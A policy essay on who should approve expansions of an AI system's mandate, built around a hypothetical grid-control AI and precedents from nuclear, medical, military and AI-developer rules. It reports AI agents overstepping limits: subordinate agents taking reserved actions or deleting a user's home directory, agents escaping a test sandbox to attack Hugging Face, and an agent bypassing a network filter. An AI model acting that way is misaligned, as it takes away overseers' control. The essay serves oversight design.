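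By May 2025, Anthropic had automated the two-person rule for its own model weights. An employee who wants access must authenticate with a physical security key, write a justification and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. Access then expires automatically. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* lists this among more than 100 security controls and describes it as a best practice borrowed from others.

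This protects against theft, because a thief who takes over one employee's account still needs a second person to approve the access. The company said it did not design these protections to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. It also listed reducing exceptions and bypasses to its controls among its next steps. The number of exceptions matters to anyone who relies on a two-person rule.

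The rule covers employees' access to the weights, not how much an AI may do. A colleague checks whether the employee has a good reason for access, and nobody outside the company takes part. Still, the rule's features would suit a grant of authority to an AI: no standing permission, a written reason, a second consent at the time of the request and automatic expiry. The grid company would mostly have to change who gives the consent.

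### How multi-key systems have failed

ICANN, the organization that coordinates the internet's domain names, keeps the master key that lets computers check that an address record is genuine. Staff and outside volunteers use the key about four times a year in a scripted ceremony, which ICANN broadcasts. Each of the two sites has seven volunteers with credentials, and three of them must be present. In February 2020 a jammed safe lock delayed the ceremony by four days. This did no harm, because an earlier ceremony had already produced signatures for the following weeks.

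The rule allowed for four absent volunteers but not for a broken lock. ICANN got through the failure because its schedule had slack. The grid company could build in similar slack by renewing a grant well before it expires. It should also keep whatever it needs to stop the AI behind a different lock from the keys that extend the AI's authority.

The Ronin bridge, which moved cryptocurrency between the network of an online game and the Ethereum blockchain, lost around $600 million in March 2022. Withdrawals required five of nine keys, and the game's developer, Sky Mavis, controlled four. A few months earlier, a separate organization had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf to cope with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended in December 2021, but nobody revoked the permission, so an attacker who got into Sky Mavis's systems had access to five signatures. The theft went unnoticed for six days.

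In Zhu and colleagues' terms, the authority cut was five counting keys and two counting organizations, and the forgotten permission reduced the second number to one. Nobody had to break the cryptography. An auditor could have found the problem on paper by listing who controlled each key and who could sign for whom. An expiry date would have removed the problem without anyone having to remember to revoke the temporary permission.

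Approvers of AI authority will come under the same pressure. A consumer representative with no secure place to keep a smart card may ask the owner's IT department to hold it, or the auditor may let the chief engineer sign during a holiday. Each of these favors reduces by one the number of people whose agreement is actually needed, while the written rule still requires four of five.

In February 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion from a wallet that required several signatures. The signers were different people with genuine keys, but they all relied on the same web-based software to show them what they were signing, and an attacker had compromised it. The software displayed a routine transfer while the transaction they signed gave away control of the wallet. More signers would have added little protection if they had looked at the same display.

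Connolly and colleagues had warned of the general problem, and they recommend that signers check each message before signing so that their devices don't sign whatever arrives. A signer who sees only a fingerprint can't do this. In the grid example, each approver's device should receive the full text of the grant, display it, and compute the fingerprint itself. The approvers should get those devices and their software from different suppliers, and none from the supplier of the AI. They would also have to compare the model's fingerprint with the one the auditor recorded during testing, since nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its weights.

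### What keys cannot stop

An AI that only recommends can gain influence without any change to its permissions. The dispatchers might come to accept 99% of the grid AI's recommendations within seconds, though no one has proposed or signed an expansion. The company could track how often and how quickly the dispatchers agree, and ask the approvers to consent to the mandate again if the dispatchers almost always agree. The company would have to set this rule separately, because the signature scheme can't determine when to ask for consent.

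Permissions can also combine. Tallam describes two agents that each read a data set they are allowed to see, and a third that merges the results into something neither set would reveal alone. The grid AI might have separate permissions to see maintenance schedules and household demand. Together these could show which neighborhoods would be dark on which evening, even though every individual check would pass.

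An agent may also exceed its scope. If it finds a stored password or a control interface that doesn't require a grant, it can act without the approvers' signatures. Keeping an AI from finding such a path depends on ordinary security work and on how the AI behaves, and it continues long after the approvers have signed.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that failures can emerge between the agents of different organizations, where no single organization's controls reach. For example, two neighboring grid operators might each give an AI a limited mandate with valid signatures, and each AI might stay within it. If the AIs respond to each other's switching, they could still overload a line that connects the two networks, and neither group of approvers would have been asked about the combination.

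## Which changes to an AI's mandate should need several approvals

A multi-key rule protects people only if it covers the changes that matter, so it has to define in advance which changes need several approvals. If the grid company had to send every software update to its five approvers, they would soon sign without reading, but if it could choose which changes to send, it would have a reason to send as few as possible. The definition also has to work for changes that nobody has thought of yet.

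### How a mandate grows

The owner's proposal removes a human decision from work the AI already does. Other expansions add new work, such as adjusting the output of power stations or spending a budget on the energy market. Doing the same work faster or in greater volume can also be an expansion, because dispatchers can look over five switching operations a day but not 500, even if the approvers allowed every kind of operation involved.

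Permission for an AI to delegate or to edit its own settings deserves more suspicion, because either one lets its mandate grow again without a new decision. An AI that can edit its own settings could raise the line loading at which it has to call a dispatcher. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists changes to an agent's own permission settings among the actions that the coding agent's safety filter blocks by default, in the same group as disabling logs.

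Replacing a model with a more capable one can also expand what an AI does, even if its permissions stay the same. Suppose the grid AI may send messages to neighboring control rooms. This permission allows little if the model can only fill in a standard form. A successor that can negotiate could do much more under the same mandate, which the approvers accepted based on evidence about the weaker model.

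Finally, the company could change the approval rule. It could lower the threshold from four approvals to three, replace a strict auditor with a lenient one, or redefine "expansion" so that fewer changes count. These changes don't affect the AI immediately, but they make later expansions easier.

### Approving a mandate or approving each action

The company wouldn't need to define what counts as an expansion of the AI's authority if people approved everything the AI did. Software developers have tried this on a large scale with coding agents. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users accepted 97% of these requests.

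Most of the requests are for harmless commands, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To test whether they are, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. During each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

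Requiring more approvers would only partly reduce the risk. If each command needed approval from four such testers, and their mistakes were independent, all four would still approve the dangerous command about 56% of the time (0.864⁴).

Anthropic was arguing for an automatic check to replace these requests, and the testers had none of their own work at stake, so ordinary users may be less careless than the study suggests. But fatigue would explain the decline during a session, and it would also affect a dispatcher on a night shift.

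People seem to pay more attention to plans. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval before starting work, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of these rejections must be about taste or a misunderstood task rather than safety. Still, someone reviewing a plan makes one decision with the whole job in view, as does someone approving a mandate.

By the definitions used here, making the automatic check the default was an expansion, since the agent now acts with fewer human decisions. Anthropic made the change based on its own tests and some by outside firms. Individual users could choose a different default, and Anthropic left the setting off for large companies at first so that their administrators could review it. The change may well have made most users safer, because the check blocked 89% of the commands that the testers had seen. An expansion can be a good idea, and a trigger only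 ensures that someone other than the expansion's sponsor considers it.

Companies will also keep proposing to remove human checks to save money. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by a software vendor's technology chief, cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. The vendor has a commercial interest in such figures.

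The EU's AI Act requires two people to check individual results from one kind of AI system, remote biometric identification, such as cameras that match faces to a watch list. Under Article 14(5), an organization may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. This rule, like the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, does not apply yet. EU or national law can lift it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are probably the main uses, where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

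A check on each result makes sense for face matching. Each match is a separate question with a fairly definite answer, a mistake can get an innocent person arrested, and a second person can check it in minutes. But the check does not limit the system's mandate. The police could connect ten times as many cameras while two people still confirmed each match.

The five approvers could require in the grid AI's mandate that two dispatchers check a few rare operations, such as cutting power to a district with a hospital. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* proposes a similar division of labor. An administrator sets limits on budget, data access and the rate of requests, software enforces them, and only unusual requests go to a person.

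### A list of changes

The simplest way to decide which changes need several approvals is to list them. For autonomous weapons, the Pentagon instead lists the exemptions and requires a senior review of any weapon not on the list. Engineers can apply a list without much argument, and software can enforce parts of it.

Lists fail when an entry covers more than it appears to. Claude Code lets users list commands that the agent may run without asking. As of June 2026, 5% of active users of the command-line version had allowed every command. Another 43% had allowed a program such as Python, which permits almost anything because the agent can write and run its own Python scripts. Anthropic ignores such rules while the automatic check is on. Its engineers acknowledge that their list of rules to ignore will always be incomplete.

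A grid company could make the same mistake by counting only "control of a new type of equipment" as an expansion. The owner could then let the AI perform 100 times as many switching operations without anyone else's approval, because switches are not a new type of equipment.

### Criteria, as for changes to a nuclear plant

Since 1962, US nuclear regulators have used a rule known as 10 CFR 50.59 to decide which reactor changes need their approval. A reactor's license rests on a safety report that describes the plant and analyzes possible accidents. Operators constantly need to change valves, procedures and software, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cannot review every change. The current text, in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, lets an operator proceed without the NRC's approval unless the change affects the license's technical specifications or meets one of eight criteria.

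Under four of the criteria, the operator needs approval if a change would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident the report has analyzed, in the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction, or in the consequences of either. Two more cover changes that could create a different type of accident or a malfunction with a different result. One protects the design limits of the barriers that hold in radioactive material. The last covers any departure from the method the operator used to show that the plant was safe.

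NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), which introduced the present criteria, explains that without the rule about methods, an operator could revise its analysis, update the safety report, and then conclude that a later change needed no approval because it passed the revised analysis. The supplier of the grid AI could do the same by replacing a hard test with an easy one that every upgrade would pass. A change to how the company tests the AI should therefore count as a change to the mandate.

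Criteria also cover parts that nobody thought to list. In an NRC example, the safety report never mentions a pump's bearings but does describe what the pump must do, so an operator who changes the bearings has to consider whether the pump will still do it. The grid AI's mandate might not mention the weather service that supplies its forecasts, but switching to a cheaper service could change how often the AI misjudges a storm.

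The 1999 notice also dropped the term "unreviewed safety question" for a change that needed approval. The NRC had found that people confused whether a change needed review with whether it was safe. Companies that write triggers for AI should expect the same confusion, because an engineer who believes an upgrade is safe may conclude that nobody else needs to review it.

The NRC lets an operator install a modification before approval, at its own risk, if the installation and any testing don't need approval. The operator can't put the modification into use until it is approved. The same rule would suit AI well. The supplier could run a new model beside the old one with no access to the switches, which would give the approvers evidence from a real winter. They would also be under some pressure to approve the model, since the company would already have paid for it.

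The main weakness is that the operator applies the criteria to its own changes. It must keep a written record of why each one did not need approval and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. That is too long for an AI whose supplier may update it every month. The grid company could send each written evaluation to the auditor before the change takes effect, and the auditor could call for a vote.

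The criteria also depend on having a good safety report to compare with, and nobody has decades of data on how often an AI misjudges a switching sequence. The NRC doesn't require calculations and accepts qualitative judgments about the frequency of accidents. The grid company could do the same, but the party that wants the change would then be making the judgment.

### An envelope approved in advance

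Approvers can also consent to a set of future changes before anyone makes them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows this for medical devices that contain AI, which manufacturers may want to retrain as new patient data arrive. In its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA asks the manufacturer to describe the planned changes, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer submits this plan with its application for the device, and approval can then cover both the device and its future modifications, according to the National Law Review. The guidance also specifies when a modification still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

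The EU AI Act makes a similar distinction when it defines a "substantial modification". This is a change after a system goes on sale or into use that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after such a change. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified and documented in advance don't count as substantial modifications.

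For most high-risk uses, including AI that serves as a safety component in electricity supply, the provider does the assessment itself. A substantial modification to the grid AI would therefore require a new assessment but no outside approval. The Act's definition of substantial modification is a useful trigger for a multi-key rule, which could require outside consent for any change that meets it.

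An envelope for the grid AI might begin with three substations and add one after each quarter without an overload, up to nine, provided that the auditor confirms the results each time. The approvers would vote once instead of seven times, but they would have to approve later steps before any evidence about them exists, so the conditions for each step matter more than the number of steps. A condition such as "The AI may take on more substations as its performance improves" would set neither a clear test nor a limit.

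Vague wording causes trouble even when nobody intends to exploit it. An early version of Anthropic's automatic check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that engineers examined, the check had recognized the danger but mistaken something the user had said earlier for consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. A mandate to "manage congestion" would leave similar room for interpretation.

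### Growth by small steps

An owner can get around any threshold by dividing a large expansion into small ones. Suppose the approvers allow the grid AI 100 switching operations a week, and the owner may raise the limit by 10% without asking them. If the 10% is measured from the current limit and the owner raises it once a month, the AI will be allowed about 314 operations a week after a year, though each increase was too small to need approval.

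An owner can expand an agent's authority without planning to, through clicks on "don't ask again" that each save a few seconds and seem harmless. In 2026, the share of Claude Code users with standing permission rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Of all users, 62% had at some point clicked "don't ask again" for commands or used a mode that skips all permission requests.

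The NRC also judges each change against the plant as it now stands, but it limits the size of each step. For radiation doses after an accident, a "minimal" increase is at most 10% of the gap between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit. If an accident would give someone at the edge of the site a thyroid dose of 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) and the limit is 300, the operator may add up to 27.5 rem. If the dose in the control room would be 4 rem and the limit is 5, the operator may add only 0.1. The steps shrink as the dose approaches the limit, so they can never add up to more than the original gap.

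The NRC also applies lower guidelines to particular accidents, such as 75 rem for an accident with spent or fresh fuel. Under that guideline, a plant that started at 25 rem could take one full step to 52.5 rem but not a second, which would bring it to 77.25 rem.

The grid company could copy the shrinking steps if the approvers set a ceiling, say 200 operations a week. Twelve steps of 10% of the remaining gap would bring the limit to about 172 instead of 314. But the owner could still use most of the gap without asking anyone. A stricter, cumulative rule would let the owner make changes alone only while the weekly limit stayed within, for instance, 20% of what the approvers last approved. The first increase, to 110, would pass, and the second, to 121, would need their consent, which would set a new baseline.

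A separate limit on each quantity is not enough, because the owner could raise the number of operations, the number of substations and the spending limit together while staying within 20% on each. Nobody has a good way to convert these into a single measure of authority, but a cruder rule would be enough. The whole mandate would go back to the approvers after five changes they did not vote on, or after a year, whichever comes first.

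Combining changes can also hide growth. The NRC worried that an operator might put several changes into one evaluation so that an improvement in one would offset a deterioration in another. An owner might likewise propose better displays for the dispatchers together with fewer dispatchers, and argue that the two cancel out. They may, but the approvers should see both changes.

The choice of baseline also matters when an operator reverses a safety improvement. Some operators complained to the NRC that if they made a plant safer and later reversed part of the change, the reversal would count as an increase in risk from the new, lower level. Their complaint was reasonable, since the rule gives an operator some reason not to record improvements. With a baseline fixed at the last vote, the grid company could make the AI safer and later let the risk return to its earlier level without another vote.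 That seems acceptable, because the risk would never rise far above the level that the approvers accepted.

### Growth through ordinary delegation

An AI's authority can also widen while it is working, even if its permissions stay the same and nobody is trying to widen it. *MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a benchmark of 600 office tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and law. In each task, the user asks for some preparatory work and reserves certain actions for later approval. For example, an agent may check pending payments to suppliers and prepare a batch, but may not pay anyone until the user agrees, even though it has access to the payment tool. The tasks contain no attacker, malicious instructions or rogue agent.

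The researchers gave the tasks to a single agent, to groups of two to eight equal agents, and to hierarchies in which one to three levels of supervisors divided the work among up to eight workers. On average across five AI models, the single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, the groups of equals in 0.7%, and the hierarchies in 11.7%. The rate for hierarchies was 2.7% with one level of supervisors and 19.8% with three.

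Owners will want the hierarchies anyway, because they finished 97.1% of the tasks, compared with about 86% for the other arrangements. But adding a third level of supervisors barely increased the number of completed tasks, and it raised the rate of unauthorized actions by 8.1 percentage points.

When a user's restriction was lost, more than 70% of the losses happened at the first handoff, when a lead agent restated the task for the others. Deeper hierarchies had more agents that could act without the restriction, though they did not lose it more often. Xu and colleagues describe a real case from July 2026 in which a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to clean up one project folder, and a subordinate agent deleted most of the user's home directory.

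The most important result for approvers is that replacing the worker agents to save money can change a system's behavior more than replacing the lead model, and tests of each model alone would not reveal this. GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model, weakened or dropped the user's restriction in 44.7% of its runs with several agents, but when all the agents were Sol, the workers rarely overstepped and the rate of unauthorized actions was 1.0%. With Sol still leading but the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano doing the work, the rate rose to 24.9%. When all the agents were Nano, it averaged about 9%.

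Xu and colleagues also compared two remedies. One checked every action against the user's original request, which it kept outside the chain of agents. This reduced unauthorized actions in every combination of models and changed the share of completed tasks by at most 4.5 percentage points. The other passed a set of permissions down the chain, which each agent could narrow but not widen, like the tokens in the design that Tallam surveys. This stopped all unauthorized actions, but it also blocked up to 54.5% of the actions the tasks required, because delegating agents could not predict which permissions later agents would need and withheld too many.

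The substation controls in the grid example already follow the better design, since they check each command against the signed grant and ignore what agents tell each other. The benchmark also supports putting permission to delegate on the list of changes that always need a vote. However, its tasks are artificial office work in English, and nobody has run the test on switching sequences. The deeper hierarchies also had more handoffs and tool calls, so depth alone may not explain the higher rates.

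### Ten changes to the grid AI

The grid company could use all three kinds of trigger. A list would name the few changes that always need a vote, an envelope would cover planned changes, and criteria would apply to everything else. The table applies these triggers to ten changes. In these examples, the approvers have already accepted a cautious version of the owner's proposal, in which the AI announces each operation and carries it out unless a dispatcher objects within ten minutes.

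| Change | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The AI also adjusts the output of power stations | Approvers | New task with new ways to fail |
| The AI may spend money on the energy market | Approvers | New tool and a budget |
| The weekly limit rises from 100 operations to 110 | Owner | Small, but counts towards the cumulative limit |
| Dispatchers get one minute to object instead of ten | Approvers | In practice removes most human decisions |
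| The AI may pass tasks to other agents | Approvers | Lets untested systems act |
| The AI may set the line loading at which it calls a dispatcher | Approvers, who should probably refuse | Lets the AI widen its own mandate |
| The supplier retrains the model on last winter's data | Owner, if the plan covers it and the auditor's tests pass | Falls within the envelope |
| The supplier installs a new and more capable model | Approvers | The old evidence no longer applies |
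| The company halves the night shift | Approvers | Fewer people can step in |
| The company lowers the threshold from four consents to three | Approvers, under the old threshold | Makes every later expansion easier |

Cutting the time dispatchers have to object looks like a settings change, so a rule that covers only new tasks and tools would miss it. A rule based on whether dispatchers can still stop a bad operation would catch it. To test this, the company could run a drill in which it announces a few faulty operations and counts how many the dispatchers stop within a minute.

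The night shift is a hard case because the company doesn't change the AI. The NRC faced a similar question when operators asked about taking equipment out of service for maintenance. It answered that a short removal needs no evaluation under the rule, but that a prolonged one seems to have the same effect as removing the equipment from the plant. By the same reasoning, leaving two dispatchers' posts vacant for a year expands the AI's authority, while their being off sick for a week does not.

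A retrained model differs from a new one only in degree, and the supplier will be tempted to describe every upgrade as retraining. The auditor could keep a set of tasks that the approved model failed, including some outside its mandate, such as finding a way around a blocked command. If the upgraded model succeeds at them, the upgrade should go to the approvers, even if the model makes fewer mistakes in its regular work.

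Regulators also revise their rules for controlling changes. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul that, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, would update some of its controls on changes to plants. The agency's chairman said it would remove "unnecessary conservatism". The NRC must publish such a proposal and invite comments before adopting it, but a company can edit its internal approval policy in an afternoon. The grid company should therefore write the threshold, the names of the approvers and the definition of an expansion into the signed grant, so that changing them requires new signatures.

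## Who approves wider AI authority today, and who should

If the grid company names its approvers in the signed grant, it has to decide who they should be. Several organizations already have rules about who must agree before an AI system gets more freedom to act. The US military has had such a rule for autonomous weapons since 2012, and the companies that build the most capable AI models have adopted their own since 2023. Under almost all of these rules, the approvers work for the organization that wants the change.

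### Autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets the rules for weapons that can select and engage targets on their own once activated. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, must all approve such a weapon before formal development starts. Before it goes into operational use, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition. At each stage, any one of the three officials can stop the weapon by withholding approval.

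Before development, the officials look mainly at plans, checking, for example, that the design lets commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that the weapon will break off or consult its operator if it can't finish an attack within the intended time and area. Before operational use they look at results, including realistic tests, a finished legal review and a demonstration that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves. The grid company could vote in the same two steps, first on running a trial and then on its results. But two of the three officials take part in both reviews and may be reluctant to conclude they were wrong the first time.

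An approved weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures change so much that the original approval no longer covers it. Countermeasures are an unusual trigger because an enemy can change them while the weapon stays the same. For the grid AI, the equivalent would be a new vote after a neighboring operator rebuilds its lines.

A working group prepares the reviews. Its members, who must be government employees or serving members of the military, include the department's lawyers, its AI office and its chief weapons tester. Breaking Defense quoted Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official then in charge of the policy, as saying that the group puts "the paper package together" while the senior reviewers decide. So the chief tester, who knows most about whether a weapon works, advises but has no vote.

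### Exemptions and the waiver

Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, don't need the senior review. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against enemy equipment under an operator's supervision are also exempt, as are weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles or mines. Horowitz told Breaking Defense that it also does not cover early research and field experiments, and that it does not prohibit any particular weapon.

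The exemption for defense is easy to justify, since a ship's crew may not have time to select incoming missiles one by one. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is harder to justify. Under the directive's definitions, a weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if software finds the targets, ranks them and times the shot, as long as an operator decides which targets to engage. The software may then make most of the decision, like any AI that draws up a short list for a person. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right.

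The department requires a written record of each finding that a weapon is exempt, and the working group advises military services on request. As with the nuclear plants, the party that wants the change is the first to judge whether it needs permission.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive both reviews, so one person can set aside a rule that normally requires three consents. The waiver clause has no time limit or reporting duty of its own. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets stricter terms for a different exception. It orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policy. An agency head may grant an exception for at most a year and must report it in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days. The same time limit and reporting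 duty could easily apply to a waiver for an autonomous weapon or an emergency grant of authority to the grid AI.

Very little is public about how the review works in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about the process, the department declined to discuss any particular weapon. Outsiders can't tell whether the three officials have ever refused anything. The directive is therefore more useful as an example of how to write such a rule than as evidence of whether it works.

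### The directive in 2026

Parts of the 2023 text may have changed, because the June 2026 memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. Annual reviews are sensible for a technology that changes this quickly, but they also give the department a yearly chance to widen the exemptions. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) points to a more basic difficulty, the lack of an agreed definition of "autonomous weapons".

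Military policy was meanwhile moving towards fewer human decisions. In April the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine without announcing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a republished Bloomberg report, the doctrine envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and acknowledges that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The statements can both be true because the doctrine describes the future and the official was describing current practice.

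In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approvals of systems that defend against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using a system, and that every refusal needs a signed explanation. If an approver does not respond within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office. The department says the memo doesn't change the rules for using these systems. Deadlines and written reasons are good practice, but if only refusals require a signed explanation, busy approvers have an incentive to approve. The grid company avoids this by requiring its approvers to give written reasons for both approvals and refusals.

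Two days after that memo, Hegseth gave one Pentagon office the central role in coordinating autonomous systems. The office's tasks include a new acquisition process that emphasizes rapid testing and fielding, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Because the office's mission is to spread autonomy, it would be a poor choice to judge whether a given weapon should have more of it.

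Congress may add limits from outside. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill that is meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force. Such a law would bind all the officials, including the one who can grant waivers.

### How AI developers decide

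AI developers' rules mostly concern whether to train or release a model, not what a customer may then let it do. A developer could approve a model for general release, and a grid company could connect the model to its switches the next day.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, separates the roles most clearly. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision and can do so without the group's participation. The group therefore can't block a release, and only OpenAI's own board of directors can reverse the decision.

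Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its 2025 versions, gave the decision to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" together. This resembles a two-person rule, although both are senior figures in the same company. They were to share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in Anthropic and can appoint a majority of its board. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, an internal governance body decides whether to release a model that reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels.

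In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a third version of its policy, which dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic had a serious argument for the change, since a pause by one company may only hand the lead to a less careful one. But it did not need the consent of any regulator or customer to withdraw the pledge.

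### OpenAI's pauses and restarts

OpenAI's decisions in the summer of 2026 illustrate how consent works inside one organization. In July a large group of its agents escaped the isolation of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On August 7 the company said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached "Critical", the highest level in its framework for cyber capabilities. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls.

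On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, the company classified the model as Critical, and two days later OpenAI began releasing the model to selected customers, with tight limits on its cyber abilities. On September 20, an agent in a training run got around a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused further training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and other work in which they used tools, and said it would resume when confident that it had additional safeguards.

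These pauses were costly, and OpenAI could impose them quickly because it needed nobody's permission. The restarts are less reassuring, because the company that had the accident also chose the remedy and judged when it was good enough. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood, contributed evidence by publishing reports on the Hugging Face attack two days before the largest run restarted, but OpenAI's framework gave neither group a vote.

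Under the definitions used for the grid AI, OpenAI's pause would have counted as a withdrawal and its restart as an expansion. The company could still have paused on its own, but it would have needed outside consent to restart.

### Whether outsiders have a veto

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer and examine its models. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator can see problems that a company's published reports leave out, and may learn of them before a release. But letting evaluators in is a smaller commitment than agreeing to stop if they object. The developer can also end a voluntary arrangement.

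The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor under the Accord might embarrass a company into changing course, but it has no power to withhold consent.

The US government has also moved to deny its suppliers a veto. After a February dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over fully autonomous weapons, the June memorandum ordered agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without government approval. This concern is reasonable because an army can't rely on equipment that a supplier can switch off. The grid company might likewise let its supplier advise on the AI's mandate but give it no key.

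### Choosing the approvers

An approver is independent only if the party that wants the expansion can't easily punish, defund, mislead or replace them. The grid company can therefore check who employs, funds, informs and appoints each candidate.

Approvers who share an employer are not fully independent of each other. The Pentagon's three reviewers have different jobs but answer to the same secretary, so if the secretary badly wants a weapon, all three feel pressure to approve it. The grid company's chief engineer also answers to the company, while the regulator and the consumer representative do not. Former and future employers matter too. For example, an auditor who hopes to join the supplier next year already has a reason to please it.

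**Funding.** An auditor whom the owner pays directly may fear losing the contract. The company could instead pay into a fund that the regulator manages, and commit the money for several years. An approver could also stand to lose money if an expansion goes wrong, which would encourage caution. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a payment standard for AI agents in which an underwriter prices the risk of a task and compensates the user if the task fails in a way the contract covers. So far the only evidence for the standard is a simulation. An insurer with a seat among the grid company's approvers would likewise pay for its own misjudgment. But it would earn a premium only if the expansion went ahead, and it would care more about insured damage than about uninsured harm, such as a home left without heat overnight.

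Disclosure helps when experts with a financial interest are hard to avoid. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked permission frameworks for AI agents third in importance among the field's priorities. Some of the paper's contributors work for companies that sell such services. The research organization RAND reviewed the paper, gave its reviewers the full list of these interests and told them to look for recommendations that the interests might have shaped. The reviewers had no financial interest in the organizations involved. The grid company could treat its supplier's evidence the same way.

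**Information.** Approvers need their own access to the system and staff who can interpret what they find. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their project after deployment. The division that helps teach the department's AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February. The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all of them are weapons. Still, if project officials can't say whether anyone will monitor a system, the senior officials above them will struggle to find out. The grid company should give its consumer representative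 a budget for technical advice before the first vote.

An owner who can replace an approver after a refusal will eventually have approvers who agree. The regulator and a consumer organization should therefore each choose their own representative, for fixed terms that don't all end in the same year. Choosing an independent auditor is harder because companies usually hire their own. The regulator could pick one from a list, and the owner could object only for stated reasons. These rules would stop the owner from simply replacing approvers who refuse, but they wouldn't prevent a slower takeover of the posts.

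L2BEAT, a website that rates blockchain networks built on top of Ethereum, is one of the few bodies to set numerical requirements for independence. Its standard covers security councils, the groups of key holders who can override such a network's software in an emergency. A council must have at least eight members whose identities are public, and at least 75% of them must consent to a decision. Enough members must come from outside the organization that runs the network to block a decision if they all refuse. In a council of eight, six must consent, so three outsiders can block a decision.

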